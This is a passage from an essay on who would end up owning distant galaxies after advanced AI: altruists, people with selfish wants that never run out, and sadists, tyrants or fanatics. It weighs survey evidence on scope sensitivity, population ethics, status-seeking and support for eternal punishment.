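Scope-sensitive altruists, who value benefits to others in proportion to how many people benefit, are among the likely buyers of distant galaxies. To them, a thousand galaxies full of happy people are a thousand times as good as one.

Hardly anyone today has plans for resources on a cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in their Forethought essay that the few who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Someone who wants comfort or a good career has no reason to think about galaxies, while someone who wants to help as many people as possible soon notices how much room there is in space. If this continues, altruists will have few rivals when contented owners start selling, and could end up with most of the surplus even if they were one person in a thousand.

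### What altruists could do with 1%

Paul Christiano was even more optimistic in his 2013 post comparing altruism with self-interest. He suspected that altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Altruists should never get less out of a galaxy, by their own standards, than other owners do, because they could always copy a use that did more good than theirs.

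Christiano expected them to do far better than that. He regards large populations as a huge source of value, but self-interested owners have little reason to create as many people as they could, or to make sure that the minds they create are happy. Their galaxies might be full of machines that feel nothing, or of minds that crave survival but get no joy from it.

Altruists who own 1% of the galaxies produce more than half the total value only if each of their galaxies is worth more than 99 of anyone else's. If other owners' galaxies each hold a thousandth as many happy people as the altruists' do, altruists account for about 91% of all happy people. If the other galaxies hold a tenth as many, the figure drops to 9%. A tenth is quite possible, since an owner who fills galaxies with blissful copies of himself also creates happy people, whatever his motives.

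Christiano says the answer depends on one's values. His are roughly aggregative, so he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who cares mainly about fairness, or about how people live in a typical galaxy, would pay more attention to the other 99%.

His estimate also treats the other galaxies as nearly worthless, but some could be terrible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. With those weights, equally intense suffering in 0.1% to 0.25% of all galaxies would cancel out the happiness in the altruists' 1%.

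### The altruists' share of the buyers

Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences, the keenest buyers, as in the whole population. If they are right, one person in 100 would have to be an altruist for altruists to make up a tenth of those buyers.

If one person in 1,000 is an altruist and everyone has an equal claim to 4 billion galaxies, altruists start with 4 million. Once contented people have sold 99% of what they own, altruists have about 40 million, or 1% of the total. This assumes all buyers have the same amount to spend, although patient saving might leave altruists with more. It also leaves out later deals between buyers.

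The altruists' share of the surplus is roughly the number of altruists divided by the number of people with linear preferences of any kind. The middle column of the table uses the guess, and the other two columns show how much the results depend on it.

| Altruists in the population | If 1 in 100 people have linear preferences | If 1 in 10 do | If 1 in 2 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 10% | 2% |
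| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The optimistic case applies when linear preferences are rare (the left-hand column). Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to expect them to become more common. People who think through their values with the help of superintelligent advisers may be much more likely to adopt linear preferences, and very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy, even if it is selfish.

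But some of the newcomers could be altruists too. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an altruist and one in 100 has linear preferences, so altruists make up 10% of the buyers. Suppose also that another 49 people in every 100 then develop linear preferences as they grow richer and reflect more. If 1% of these newcomers are altruists, the altruists' share of the buyers falls to about 1.2%. If a quarter of them are, it rises to about 25%. Today's billionaires give modestly, which suggests that the proportion of altruists among newcomers would be closer to 1%, though today's billionaires have not had superintelligent advisers to help them reflect.

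### Whether people respond to numbers

The number of altruists depends partly on how many people think helping a million others is much better than helping a thousand. Economists came across this question while studying contingent valuation, a method of asking people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, in order to put a price on it.

After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon expected government agencies to use such surveys to calculate what it owed, and hired researchers to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned people in two shopping malls about covering waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. They told one group that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

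| Birds saved | People asked | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Offers varied so much between people that a real increase of $20 or $30 could have gone undetected, but anyone who valued birds in proportion to their number would have offered far more for 200,000 than for 2,000. The average offer per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

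Exxon stood to gain if courts distrusted these surveys, although a member of the team says the company did not pressure the team. Economists who use the method readily concede that a survey can come out this way, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, but they have replied that such results are not typical. Later debate turned to how large a response is large enough, which Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) address in a reply, *On the adequacy of scope test results*. A survey can pass a scope test even if the preferences it shows are far from linear. If people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $160 for 200,000, they would be responding to the number, but very weakly.

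Each person in the bird survey also saw only one of the numbers. People are much more likely to choose the option that does more good when they can compare options side by side. A galaxy owner with a competent adviser would see the comparison, so the survey may reflect how people respond to an isolated number more than what they would want after thinking it over.

People can also be more sensitive to proportions than to totals. In a 2006 experiment, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. Someone who thinks this way might be delighted to see the whole Milky Way flourish but feel little urge to add a few million more galaxies.

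### Whether adding happy people is good

An altruist could care about how many people they help and still see no reason to fill empty galaxies with new people. Many philosophers have found it intuitive that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that most other people don't share this view. Across nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total, people thought it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one. They cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population, and put more weight on the total when prompted to reflect. This slightly supports the idea that reflection would produce more altruists with linear preferences, though a few minutes of thought in an online survey is very different from a lifetime of reflection with a superintelligent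 adviser.

In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, reviewer Stijn Bruers says he has only weak confidence in the result about creating people, because he expects the answers to depend on which other populations participants could have chosen. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* adds that participants also thought it good to create people with neutral lives, which is hard to reconcile with giving extra weight to suffering.

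An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears comes closer to the choice a galaxy buyer faces. As Caviola and colleagues describe it, Spears asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more". When everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better. When the lives were merely good, 35% did. Some of those who disagreed were worried about overpopulation, which would matter less with billions of empty galaxies. Even so, most people didn't think adding many excellent lives was an improvement, and those who did didn't have to pay for them.

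### How many people would act on it

A scope-sensitive altruist has to be generous towards strangers and also care how much good her generosity does. Psychologists have developed a scale for each trait. The expansive altruism scale measures how willing people are to use their own time and money to help others who are far away. The effectiveness-focus scale measures how willing they are to do the most good even when they would rather help in some other way. The two traits are only weakly related, so many people have one without the other. Among 534 Americans, 14% averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, and 3% averaged at least 6.

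*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reports a survey of 938 New York University students that also used the scales. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. After reading a short introduction to the movement, 8.8% agreed with its basic ideas, wanted to learn more and scored highly on both scales.

Far fewer would probably do anything about it. Only 22 students, about 2% of the sample, clicked a link to sign up for a newsletter. One commenter guessed that 5% of the most sympathetic students, or 0.4% of all the students, might take major action. Another, who had seen many members of university clubs drift into other careers, thought that people who agree with the ideas are seldom motivated to act on them.

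These percentages give very different answers under Moorhouse and MacAskill's rule. If 8.8% of people are altruists, they make up 88% of the people with linear preferences. If 0.4% are, they make up 4%. The rule can't hold if more than 10% of people are altruists, since altruists would then make up more than 100% of the buyers. Students at one American university aren't typical of the world's population, and 0.4% is a guess.

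People who sympathize with effective altruism don't necessarily care about the very long-term future either. The researchers also gave the students a short text about threats to humanity's survival, including one expert's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction this century. About half the students put the risk at 10% or more. Of those, 48% did not consider reducing it a global priority.

Donors' behaviour also suggests that scope-sensitive altruists are rare. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, write that the most effective charities do hundreds of times as much good as typical ones, yet few donors make effectiveness a priority. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* puts the figure more cautiously at 100 times the average or more, but agrees that most donations don't go to the most effective charities. In a rich future, donors who don't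 prioritise effectiveness might give away a galaxy without considering how many people it would help.

### Why altruists may not act as one buyer

Adding up all the altruists makes sense only if they want roughly the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who have both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They could still disagree about almost everything they would do with a galaxy. They would have to settle which experiences are best and what kinds and sizes of brain produce them most efficiently, even though nobody has had most of the experiences that minds running on computers might have.

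Differences in what altruists value hardly matter today, because someone who wants people to feel good and someone who wants people to get what they want will both support curing malaria. But with a galaxy to fill, the first might create minds in a state of uniform bliss with few desires of any kind, which the second might consider a waste of the galaxy.

This affects Christiano's estimate, because he had in mind altruists whose values were broadly like his own. In the example where altruists with 1% of the galaxies account for 91% of the happy people, suppose one of them owns only a tiny part of that 1% and thinks the others' galaxies are a tenth as good as hers. By her standards, the altruists' share of the value falls to about half. If she thinks their galaxies are only a thousandth as good, they are worth no more to her than those of selfish owners. Christiano was hopeful on this point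 because he sympathized with many other people's hopes for the future and expected people's values to end up fairly close together after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful. They argue that if there are no objective moral facts, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to arrive at the same detailed view.

Altruists who want whatever is truly best, and admit they don't yet know what that is, have a reason to work together. They could buy galaxies jointly and leave them empty while they investigate. The arrangement would last only as long as they expected to reach the same answer.

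Altruists also disagree about how much weight to give suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked people to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 75% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average for extreme cases was still 72% when another group used a scale on which the best and worst experiences were equally far from neutral, so a belief that torture is more intense than falling in love probably doesn't fully explain the result.

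People seem to be stricter when they imagine creating the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study for the same research, in which people typically wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns to make preventing suffering a priority, and the pilot had only 172 participants. Still, the difference between the two standards could determine whether an altruist wants a galaxy settled. If 2% of its inhabitants were unhappy, there would be 49 happy people for each unhappy one, which would satisfy someone who required three to one, but someone who required 100 to one would rather the galaxy stayed empty.

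Altruists can differ over methods as well as aims. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compares effective altruists with people who have given a kidney or other organ to a stranger. Both groups care more impartially about others than typical adults do, but the effective altruists are more willing to harm a few people to benefit many, and they put less weight on traditional values such as respect for authority and returning favours. An organ donor might refuse to join a project that used ruthless methods to acquire galaxies.

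Some altruists may not want to populate space. MacAskill mentions groups that might want to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos. These groups would be easy to accommodate if they wanted to protect a few thousand nebulae, but if they thought every settled galaxy was a loss, they would have reason to buy as many galaxies as they could.

### When altruists have little to trade

Altruists can gain by trading with contented owners, but people with linear preferences often have nothing to offer one another, which makes disagreement among altruists matter more. Suppose Clara wants as much bliss as possible and David wants as much wisdom as possible. Each owns 50 galaxies and values each additional galaxy as much as the first. If Clara swaps a galaxy with David, neither gains. Contented owners will sell because they would rather have something sooner, closer or safer. Clara and David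 have no such reasons to trade with each other, because they are equally patient, don't mind distance and care only about the average outcome of a gamble.

They can both do better only if the same galaxy can serve both aims. Suppose they could fill one with minds that are blissful and wise. To Clara it would be worth a fraction a of a galaxy devoted to bliss, and to David it would be worth a fraction b of a galaxy devoted to wisdom. If Clara supplies a fraction x of the galaxies that they use in this way, she gains when a is greater than x, and David gains when b is greater than 1 − x. Some value of x will suit them both only if

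a + b > 1.

| Worth to Clara (a) | Worth to David (b) | A deal that helps both | Clara's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Each puts in all 50 galaxies | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Clara puts in 50, David about 9 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | None | 50 | 50 |

In the top row, cooperation is worth almost as much to them as doubling what they own. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such uses of resources hybrid goods, but doubt that people with linear preferences will often find good ones. If the best ways to produce bliss and wisdom are each very specific, a mind designed for both will probably be mediocre at each.

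People whose views seem close may gain the least from trading with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist, who would want different things from the same resources. Similarly, Clara might gain less from trading with someone who wanted a different kind of bliss than with someone who only wanted to prevent suffering. He would not object to the bliss if she could guarantee that nobody in her galaxies would ever suffer, and he might give her his own galaxies in return for strict safeguards.

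She could not make that bargain with someone who wanted every galaxy left untouched. If they settled half of a galaxy and left the other half alone, each would value it half as much as a galaxy used entirely as they wished. Then a + b is exactly 1, and neither gains anything over keeping the galaxies they started with.

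## Self-interested people whose wants do not run out

Many selfish wants run out, since nobody needs a galaxy to be comfortable, and people with only such wants would give altruists little competition for the surplus. But Forethought points out that a selfish preference can also be linear. Someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss would be exactly twice as good for her as 1,000 would bid for galaxies as keenly as any altruist.

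### A longer life

The critic who proposed banning the sale of space claims was concerned more with lifespan than with luxury. Running a mind uses up negentropy, roughly the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. The critic concludes that a person with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand, just because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

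A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, the energy the Sun gives off over ten billion years could power one mind for about 2 × 10^35 years, and a galaxy of a hundred billion such stars could power it for about 2 × 10^46 years.

Owning a thousand galaxies instead of one also makes a life a thousand times as long only if people die from running out of energy. If the chance of dying in a war or from a software fault were one in a trillion each year, someone would live about a trillion years on average, whether she owned one galaxy or a thousand. More galaxies might let her keep more backups of herself, but a few well-separated backups would probably give her most of the protection. She may also want her mind to grow, since a brain of fixed size would have to keep forgetting things. If the energy she needs each year rises in proportion to her age, a thousand times the energy makes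 her life only about 32 times as long.

Even if the ratio is right, she may not care about all those years equally. If she discounts future years at a constant rate δ, a life of T more years is worth

(1 − e^(−δT)) / δ

to her now, counted in years as valuable as the next one. This can never exceed 1/δ.

| Discount rate per year | Most that any lifespan can be worth | Lifespan that gives 99% of that |
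|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 460 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 46,000 years |
| One billionth | 1 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| Zero | No limit | None |

The 4.6 billion years in the third row would take about eight billionths of a second of the Sun's output. For a person with any plausible discount rate above zero, one star is more than enough.

Psychologists often find that people's discount rates fall as the delay grows, which changes the result a little. If the year that starts t years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + t), a lifespan of T years is worth ln(1 + T), which grows without limit. But to someone who discounts this way, one galaxy would be worth about 107 and a thousand galaxies about 114. She would value a thousand galaxies a thousand times as much as one only if she valued the trillionth year, and every year after it, as much as the coming year.

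Some people, including many of the effective altruists who answered Trammell's question, say they don't discount at all. They may mean it, but effective altruists are an unusual group. It is also hard to know whether anyone's answer would hold over a trillion years, since nobody is known to have lived past 122.

Discounting also describes only what she wants now. When the trillionth year is about to begin, she will probably want it as much as people today want their next year. If she sold her galaxy at the start, she might then regret it. The wish for a longer life may therefore do little to raise the price at which most people first sell, but it could lead some of them to buy much later.

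### Copies of oneself

An impatient person can get more out of her resources by making copies of herself, because the copies can all live at once. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year values her own life, however long, at no more than 100 years. But if she counts her copies' years as her own, she could value the lives of a million copies at 100 million years. Her want is then linear in resources, however impatient she is.

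This works only for nearby resources. Copies in the Andromeda galaxy couldn't start living for at least 2.5 million years, so at a discount rate of 1% a year they would be worth almost nothing to an impatient person who wanted copies. Even at a rate of one billionth a year, a copy 5 billion light years away would be worth less than 1% of a copy here. She might fight hard for a share of the Sun and sell her distant galaxies for very little.

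Whether she wants more copies depends on what she thinks a copy is. Forethought imagines someone who would find 2,000 identical blissful copies of himself twice as good as 1,000. Others would say that running an identical experience again adds nothing, so one copy is enough. If the copies lead different lives, they become separate people with plans of their own, and she may come to feel about them as a parent does about children. Most billionaires could afford to raise thousands of children but have only a handful. This is weak evidence that few people want as many successors as they can get, though children need more of a parent's attention than copies would and are less like the parent.

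### Collections and monuments

A want can have a definite limit and still require all available resources. In one of Forethought's examples, a multi-millionaire wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them because their owners would rather have his money, although museums and some sentimental owners will refuse to sell. If he ever gets the last coin, he can stop collecting. Someone who wanted every reachable galaxy could also stop, but only after taking all 4 billion.

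A coin collector may value the last coin more than the first because it completes the set. Someone who felt the same way about collecting galaxies would rather gamble on getting all of them than accept half, as would Tomasik's person who wants one enormous happy brain.

The shrine builder has no fixed number of shrines to complete. He may simply like the idea of more shrines, even if he knows nobody will ever see them. People probably build monuments more often to impress somebody, and then the size they want depends on what everyone else has built.

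### Being ahead of other people

*Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) reports the best-known test of how much people care about rank, a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's school of public health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that quotes the results, reports that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the things for which people most often chose higher rank, and that they did so least often for vacation time.

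Later surveys found the same pattern, usually in a smaller share of respondents. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) found mostly consistent results in France. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed 1,552 adults in Germany and also let them answer that they had no preference. *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) surveyed 1,119 Americans and added an option in which everyone earned the same, which a quarter chose. The table gives the income questions, including the version of Mageli's with the highest incomes.

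| Survey | Higher rank | Higher income | Share choosing higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway | $50,000 a year, others $25,000 | $100,000 a year, others $200,000 | About half |
| Mageli | $6,800 a month, others $5,600 | $8,000 a month, others $9,200 | 45% |
| Behringer and colleagues | €3,000 a month, others €2,000 | €4,000 a month, others €6,000 | 33% |

Whether people choose rank depends partly on its price. In another survey, *Standing in Others' Shoes*, the share choosing rank fell from 61% to 43% as people had to give up more income for it.

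Mageli's study varied how rich the imaginary people were. When she quadrupled all the incomes in the question, the share choosing rank rose from 40% to 45%. The share stayed flat for house size and fell for college entrance test scores. These results give no sign that people stop caring about relative income once they have enough, though $6,800 a month is far less than the resources of a galaxy. A follow-up survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), found that a person's own income made no significant difference to their answers. Health and safety were among the things for which rank mattered least, which suggests that people would want a longer life for its own sake rather than to outlive others.

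In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (2025), Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues paid Americans to predict what most others would choose. People may not admit to caring about status, but the researchers expected them to project their own wishes onto others. Judging by these predictions, people would on average give up 0.164% of their income to make the average income of others 1% lower, and 0.259% to seem 1% richer to others. When asked directly and without payment, people said they would rather seem poorer. Preferences also varied widely, and some people would pay to make others richer.

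On those figures, if everyone's income rose by 1%, other people's gains would cancel only about a sixth of the benefit to each person. A much larger study, *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), suggests that those gains could cancel nearly all of it. It used surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, well-being was more closely related to people's income rank within the country than to their income. In most of the analyses, income had no significant effect beyond that of rank.

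Killingsworth found that happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, but some of the rise he found among Americans may come from being ahead of other Americans, since income and rank are almost perfectly correlated within a single country (the average correlation in the 109 countries was 0.97). If so, making everyone a billion times richer would add less happiness than his curve implies. But the result about rank is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, and income mattered again when they left out differences between countries in things like health spending.

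In *People barely care about relative income*, an online discussion of the economist Bryan Caplan's views, one commenter finds it convincing that people don't care much about being richer than their neighbours. But the commenter replies that people could still care about how they compare with their peers, who would stay the same if they moved to a poorer area.

### Why a contest for status has no ceiling

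Suppose two rivals have all the comforts they want and compete by building monuments. One uses x galaxies and the other y, and each gets a share of the public's admiration equal to their share of the building, so the first gets x/(x + y). When the monuments are the same size, a small addition to one raises its builder's share by 1/(4x) per galaxy. That gain shrinks as the monuments grow, as marginal utility does for someone with logarithmic wants, but it never reaches zero. Since neither rival has a better use for a spare galaxy, both keep building.

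If two people competing for admiration each use one galaxy, each gets half the admiration, and the split is the same if each uses a billion. Neither can get more than all of it, so their satisfaction has a limit even though the amount of resources they will use to pursue it does not. Harvard Magazine compares this kind of competition to an accelerating treadmill on which everyone runs at the same rate and nobody gets ahead. Its example is cosmetic surgery, which raises the standard of looks for everybody else.

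One person's gain can also make others less generous. *Social comparison, personal relative deprivation, and materialism* reports an experiment in which people who learned that others like them had more spending money felt more resentful than people who learned that they had about the same. They also cared more about having extra money for themselves relative to giving more to charity. If this carries over to the very rich, a few people collecting galaxies could lead others who had been content to want more too. Frank (2005) gives an evolutionary reason to expect such feelings. Even the worst famines left some food, which went to those who had more resources than others, so people who cared about being ahead were more likely to survive.

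Competing for status doesn't always use up resources, though. People can compete as fiercely at chess or poetry as at building. When only the order matters, a leader needs to be only slightly ahead. The University of Vermont uses the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses" to describe later research by Solnick, and someone who wants only that can stop acquiring more once their neighbors stop. How much people care about rank also varies between societies. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80% weaker in the countries where people were most involved in civic life.

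Bottan and colleagues found that people care much more about looking rich than about privately knowing they are richer than others. Someone who mainly wants to look rich might be satisfied with being listed on a public register as the owner of a distant galaxy, since nobody on Earth could see what happened there for millions or billions of years. He could let an altruist fill the galaxy with happy people as long as he was still listed as its owner.

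### Barnett and Wei Dai on selfish spending

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks most future spending will be selfish because most spending is selfish now. People spend the vast majority of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. He expects that if people learn to make AI do what they want, they will use it to consume more, and he doubts that philosophical reflection will change many people's preferences. He notes that we are much richer than our ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger fraction of our income.

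Wei Dai, the computer engineer who had discussed space colonization with Hanson, asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. Dai expected people to satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once they were far richer. Most spending would then go to moral aims that can use any amount of resources. He admitted that he might be failing to imagine what selfish people could want. He thought economic forces select for those who want resources and are good at getting them, but leave a lot of freedom in how to use the resources once the rush to acquire them ends. Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satisfied.

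Barnett could be right about how strong selfish wants are but wrong about who gets the surplus. In the spending model, the surplus goes to a moral want that never levels off, even a weak one, unless a stronger selfish want also never levels off. A patient person who counts copies of herself as herself has such a selfish want, and someone who doesn't discount the years of her own life might too.

Billionaires' current behavior can't settle the disagreement. They give modestly, which fits poorly with Wei Dai's view, but they also spend little of their money on themselves, which fits poorly with Barnett's. They could still give away the rest or spend it on themselves. Forethought takes their modest giving as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic, especially once technology offers them more to buy for themselves.

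Better evidence would come from people who could buy those things. If a treatment added fifty healthy years for a million dollars, and each further fifty years cost the same, we could see whether rich people stopped after a few treatments and gave the rest of their money away. If people could run copies of themselves but had to pay for each one, we could see how many they made. Wei Dai's view implies that the selfish share of spending would jump when such goods first went on sale and then fall as buyers grew richer, while Barnett's implies that it would stay high.

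Wei Dai also raised the possibility that wars, races and extravagant displays would use up most of the resources before anyone could enjoy them. Barnett thought this unlikely, because past competition has not destroyed nearly everything and may have increased total consumption by encouraging innovation. Wei Dai would consider such waste a strategic error more than selfishness. In the monument contest, however, neither builder is making a mistake, because whoever stopped alone would lose admiration to the other. Better advice wouldn't help them unless it led to an agreement they could both enforce.

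## Sadists, tyrants and fanatics

A man who fills galaxies with shrines to himself wastes them by an altruist's standards but doesn't hurt anyone, whereas sadists, tyrants and fanatics might. A sadist wants people to suffer, a tyrant wants people to obey him, and a fanatic wants everyone to live by one doctrine. One person can fit more than one of these descriptions, as Stalin probably did. The distinctions still matter because wealth affects each type's wants differently, and some of them would hardly bid for the surplus at all.

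### What each of them would do with a galaxy

Cruel people mostly seem to enjoy hurting someone they can see. A sadist of this kind can attend to only so many victims and gains nothing from suffering in a galaxy he will never visit, so he would sell his distant claims as readily as anyone else. But he could still do enormous harm with a small share, because he would decide what happened there. A star like the Sun could power about 2 × 10^25 minds at 20 watts each, which is more than two thousand trillion for every person now alive. A rarer kind of sadist would value suffering whether or not he ever learned of it, and he would want every galaxy he could get.

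If a tyrant cares about the share of people who obey him, his ambition has a limit. Once his last rival submits, he has everything he wanted, and empty galaxies add nothing. He might still refuse to let anyone else have them, because a free colony could grow into a rival. If he cares instead about how many people he rules, his ambition has no limit, because he could keep creating new subjects. Buying claims is a poor way to get obedience, since the seller keeps the money and still doesn't obey him. He would do better to capture whatever body enforces the claims. Two tyrants can't settle their differences by trade, because each needs the other to submit.

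How many resources a fanatic wants depends on his doctrine. Believers can convert every living person with very few resources, but they need far more to multiply or to consecrate every star. Believers in many doctrines also condemn what other people do with their own property. Unlike the shrine builder, who doesn't mind what the altruist does next door, a fanatic might consider minds on computers an abomination, however happy they are, and try to stop anyone from creating them anywhere. Controlling half the galaxies might then be worth much less than half as much to him as controlling all of them.

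Even total victory may not satisfy a fanatical movement, because it can keep widening its definition of an enemy and so always find more people to punish. During the Terror in revolutionary France and during Mao's Cultural Revolution, people competed to prove their devotion by denouncing others for lacking it.

### Cruel people and their chances of power

Psychologists measure personality traits rather than how people would use a galaxy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists four traits, together called the "dark tetrad", that seem dangerous in people with power: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

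Estimates of how common these traits are depend heavily on the method. Interviewers who use the standard checklist for psychopathy, which scores callousness, lack of remorse and similar traits, find it in about 1% of adults, while other methods give figures several times higher. A large American survey in the 2000s found that about 6% of people had met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder at some time in their lives. A stricter count of the same data, which included only people whose symptoms caused distress or problems, cut this to about 1%. Sadism has no comparable figure. Psychiatrists dropped sadistic personality disorder from their main diagnostic manual in 1994, and researchers now usually score it on a scale with no agreed cutoff.

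These figures don't measure how many people would torture someone. A psychopath may be indifferent to suffering without wanting anyone to suffer, and a narcissist may only want admiration.

Uncommon traits can be much more common among rulers. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argue that malevolent people often rise to power. Such people tend to want power more than others do, and they have fewer scruples about lying or killing to get it. If 1% of people had these traits and were ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, they would make up about 9% of leaders. (The factor of ten is only an illustration.)

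The rule for allocating galaxies affects how many of them cruel people get. If governments and armies divide space according to their existing power, the cruel people who rose to lead them will also own more of it. If everyone receives an equal claim, a sadist starts with the same half-galaxy as his neighbours. Althaus and Baumann want better measures of malevolent traits, which might help keep such people out of powerful positions, but a skilled manipulator will not answer a questionnaire honestly.

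### Fanatics and their record

Fanatics can be quite unlike sadists. Many are willing to die for their cause, which a selfish person wouldn't be, and their followers are often ordinary people looking for certainty. Researchers who recently studied mass killings since 1800 defined fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. They judged it a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest cases. The exceptions were the First World War, which they attributed mainly to rivalry between states, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed.

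Critics replied that Genghis Khan needed no doctrine to kill on a huge scale, and that ideology often supplies a reason for wars that would have happened anyway. It is also unclear which ideologies count as fanatical. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist purges in Indonesia, which the United States encouraged, killed between 500,000 and a million people. One of the researchers blames American anti-communist fanaticism rather than liberal democracy. He may be right, but if an ideology counts as fanatical whenever it leads to mass murder, the link between fanaticism and mass murder is partly true by definition.

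The same researchers estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are fanatics. They based this mostly on polls about religious and political violence, but also on one in which about a fifth of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society. Many people who hold that view would presumably never hurt anyone for it. The researchers acknowledge that the total depends on where they set the threshold for fanaticism.

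The researchers consider only three governments clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. These countries have about 2% of the world's people but only 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatical states tend to fall behind because they drive out talented people, quarrel with possible allies and reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Nazi Germany, for example, drove out many of its best physicists. But a legal system that protected everyone's galaxies would also protect fanatical states from losing theirs to more successful rivals. A regime that began with 0.5% of the galaxies could keep them for as long as the system lasted.

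Better information might not change a fanatic's mind. Someone who believes that a book contains the whole truth may see no reason to revise his views when an AI adviser points out a mistake, and he may wish he were more devout rather than more open-minded.

### Support for eternal punishment

The researchers also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. They counted a respondent as a supporter only if she agreed with a statement like those in the table, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people deserve that fate.

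| Statement, in short | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Belief in a religious hell can't fully explain these answers, because most people in China are not religious. People who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, so many supporters were probably neither sadists nor fanatics.

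These answers may be weak evidence. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the participants, many for failing attention checks or giving inconsistent answers, and a reader of the results suspected that some careless participants remained. Someone who always clicked the most extreme answer would pass all three tests every time, although someone clicking at random would pass them only about 4% of the time, which is below every figure in the table. Agreeing with a statement in an online survey is also very different from acting on it.

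Even if some supporters of such punishment meant it, they would need few resources to carry it out. Running 80 million minds, one per cent of humanity, at 20 watts each would take 1.6 gigawatts, about the output of a large power station. Someone who wanted this could sell every galaxy he owned, keep a small part of one planet, and still punish his victims for billions of years. He would want more resources only if he kept finding new people he thought deserved punishment, as a fanatic surrounded by trillions of unbelievers might.

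### How a few per cent can cancel the rest

Whether a small amount of cruelty outweighs a great deal of happiness depends on how much harm a unit of resources can do compared with the good that another unit does. Call this ratio r. If a share h of all resources goes to harm and the rest goes to good, the total value is

(1 − h) − r·h,

which reaches zero when h = 1/(1 + r).

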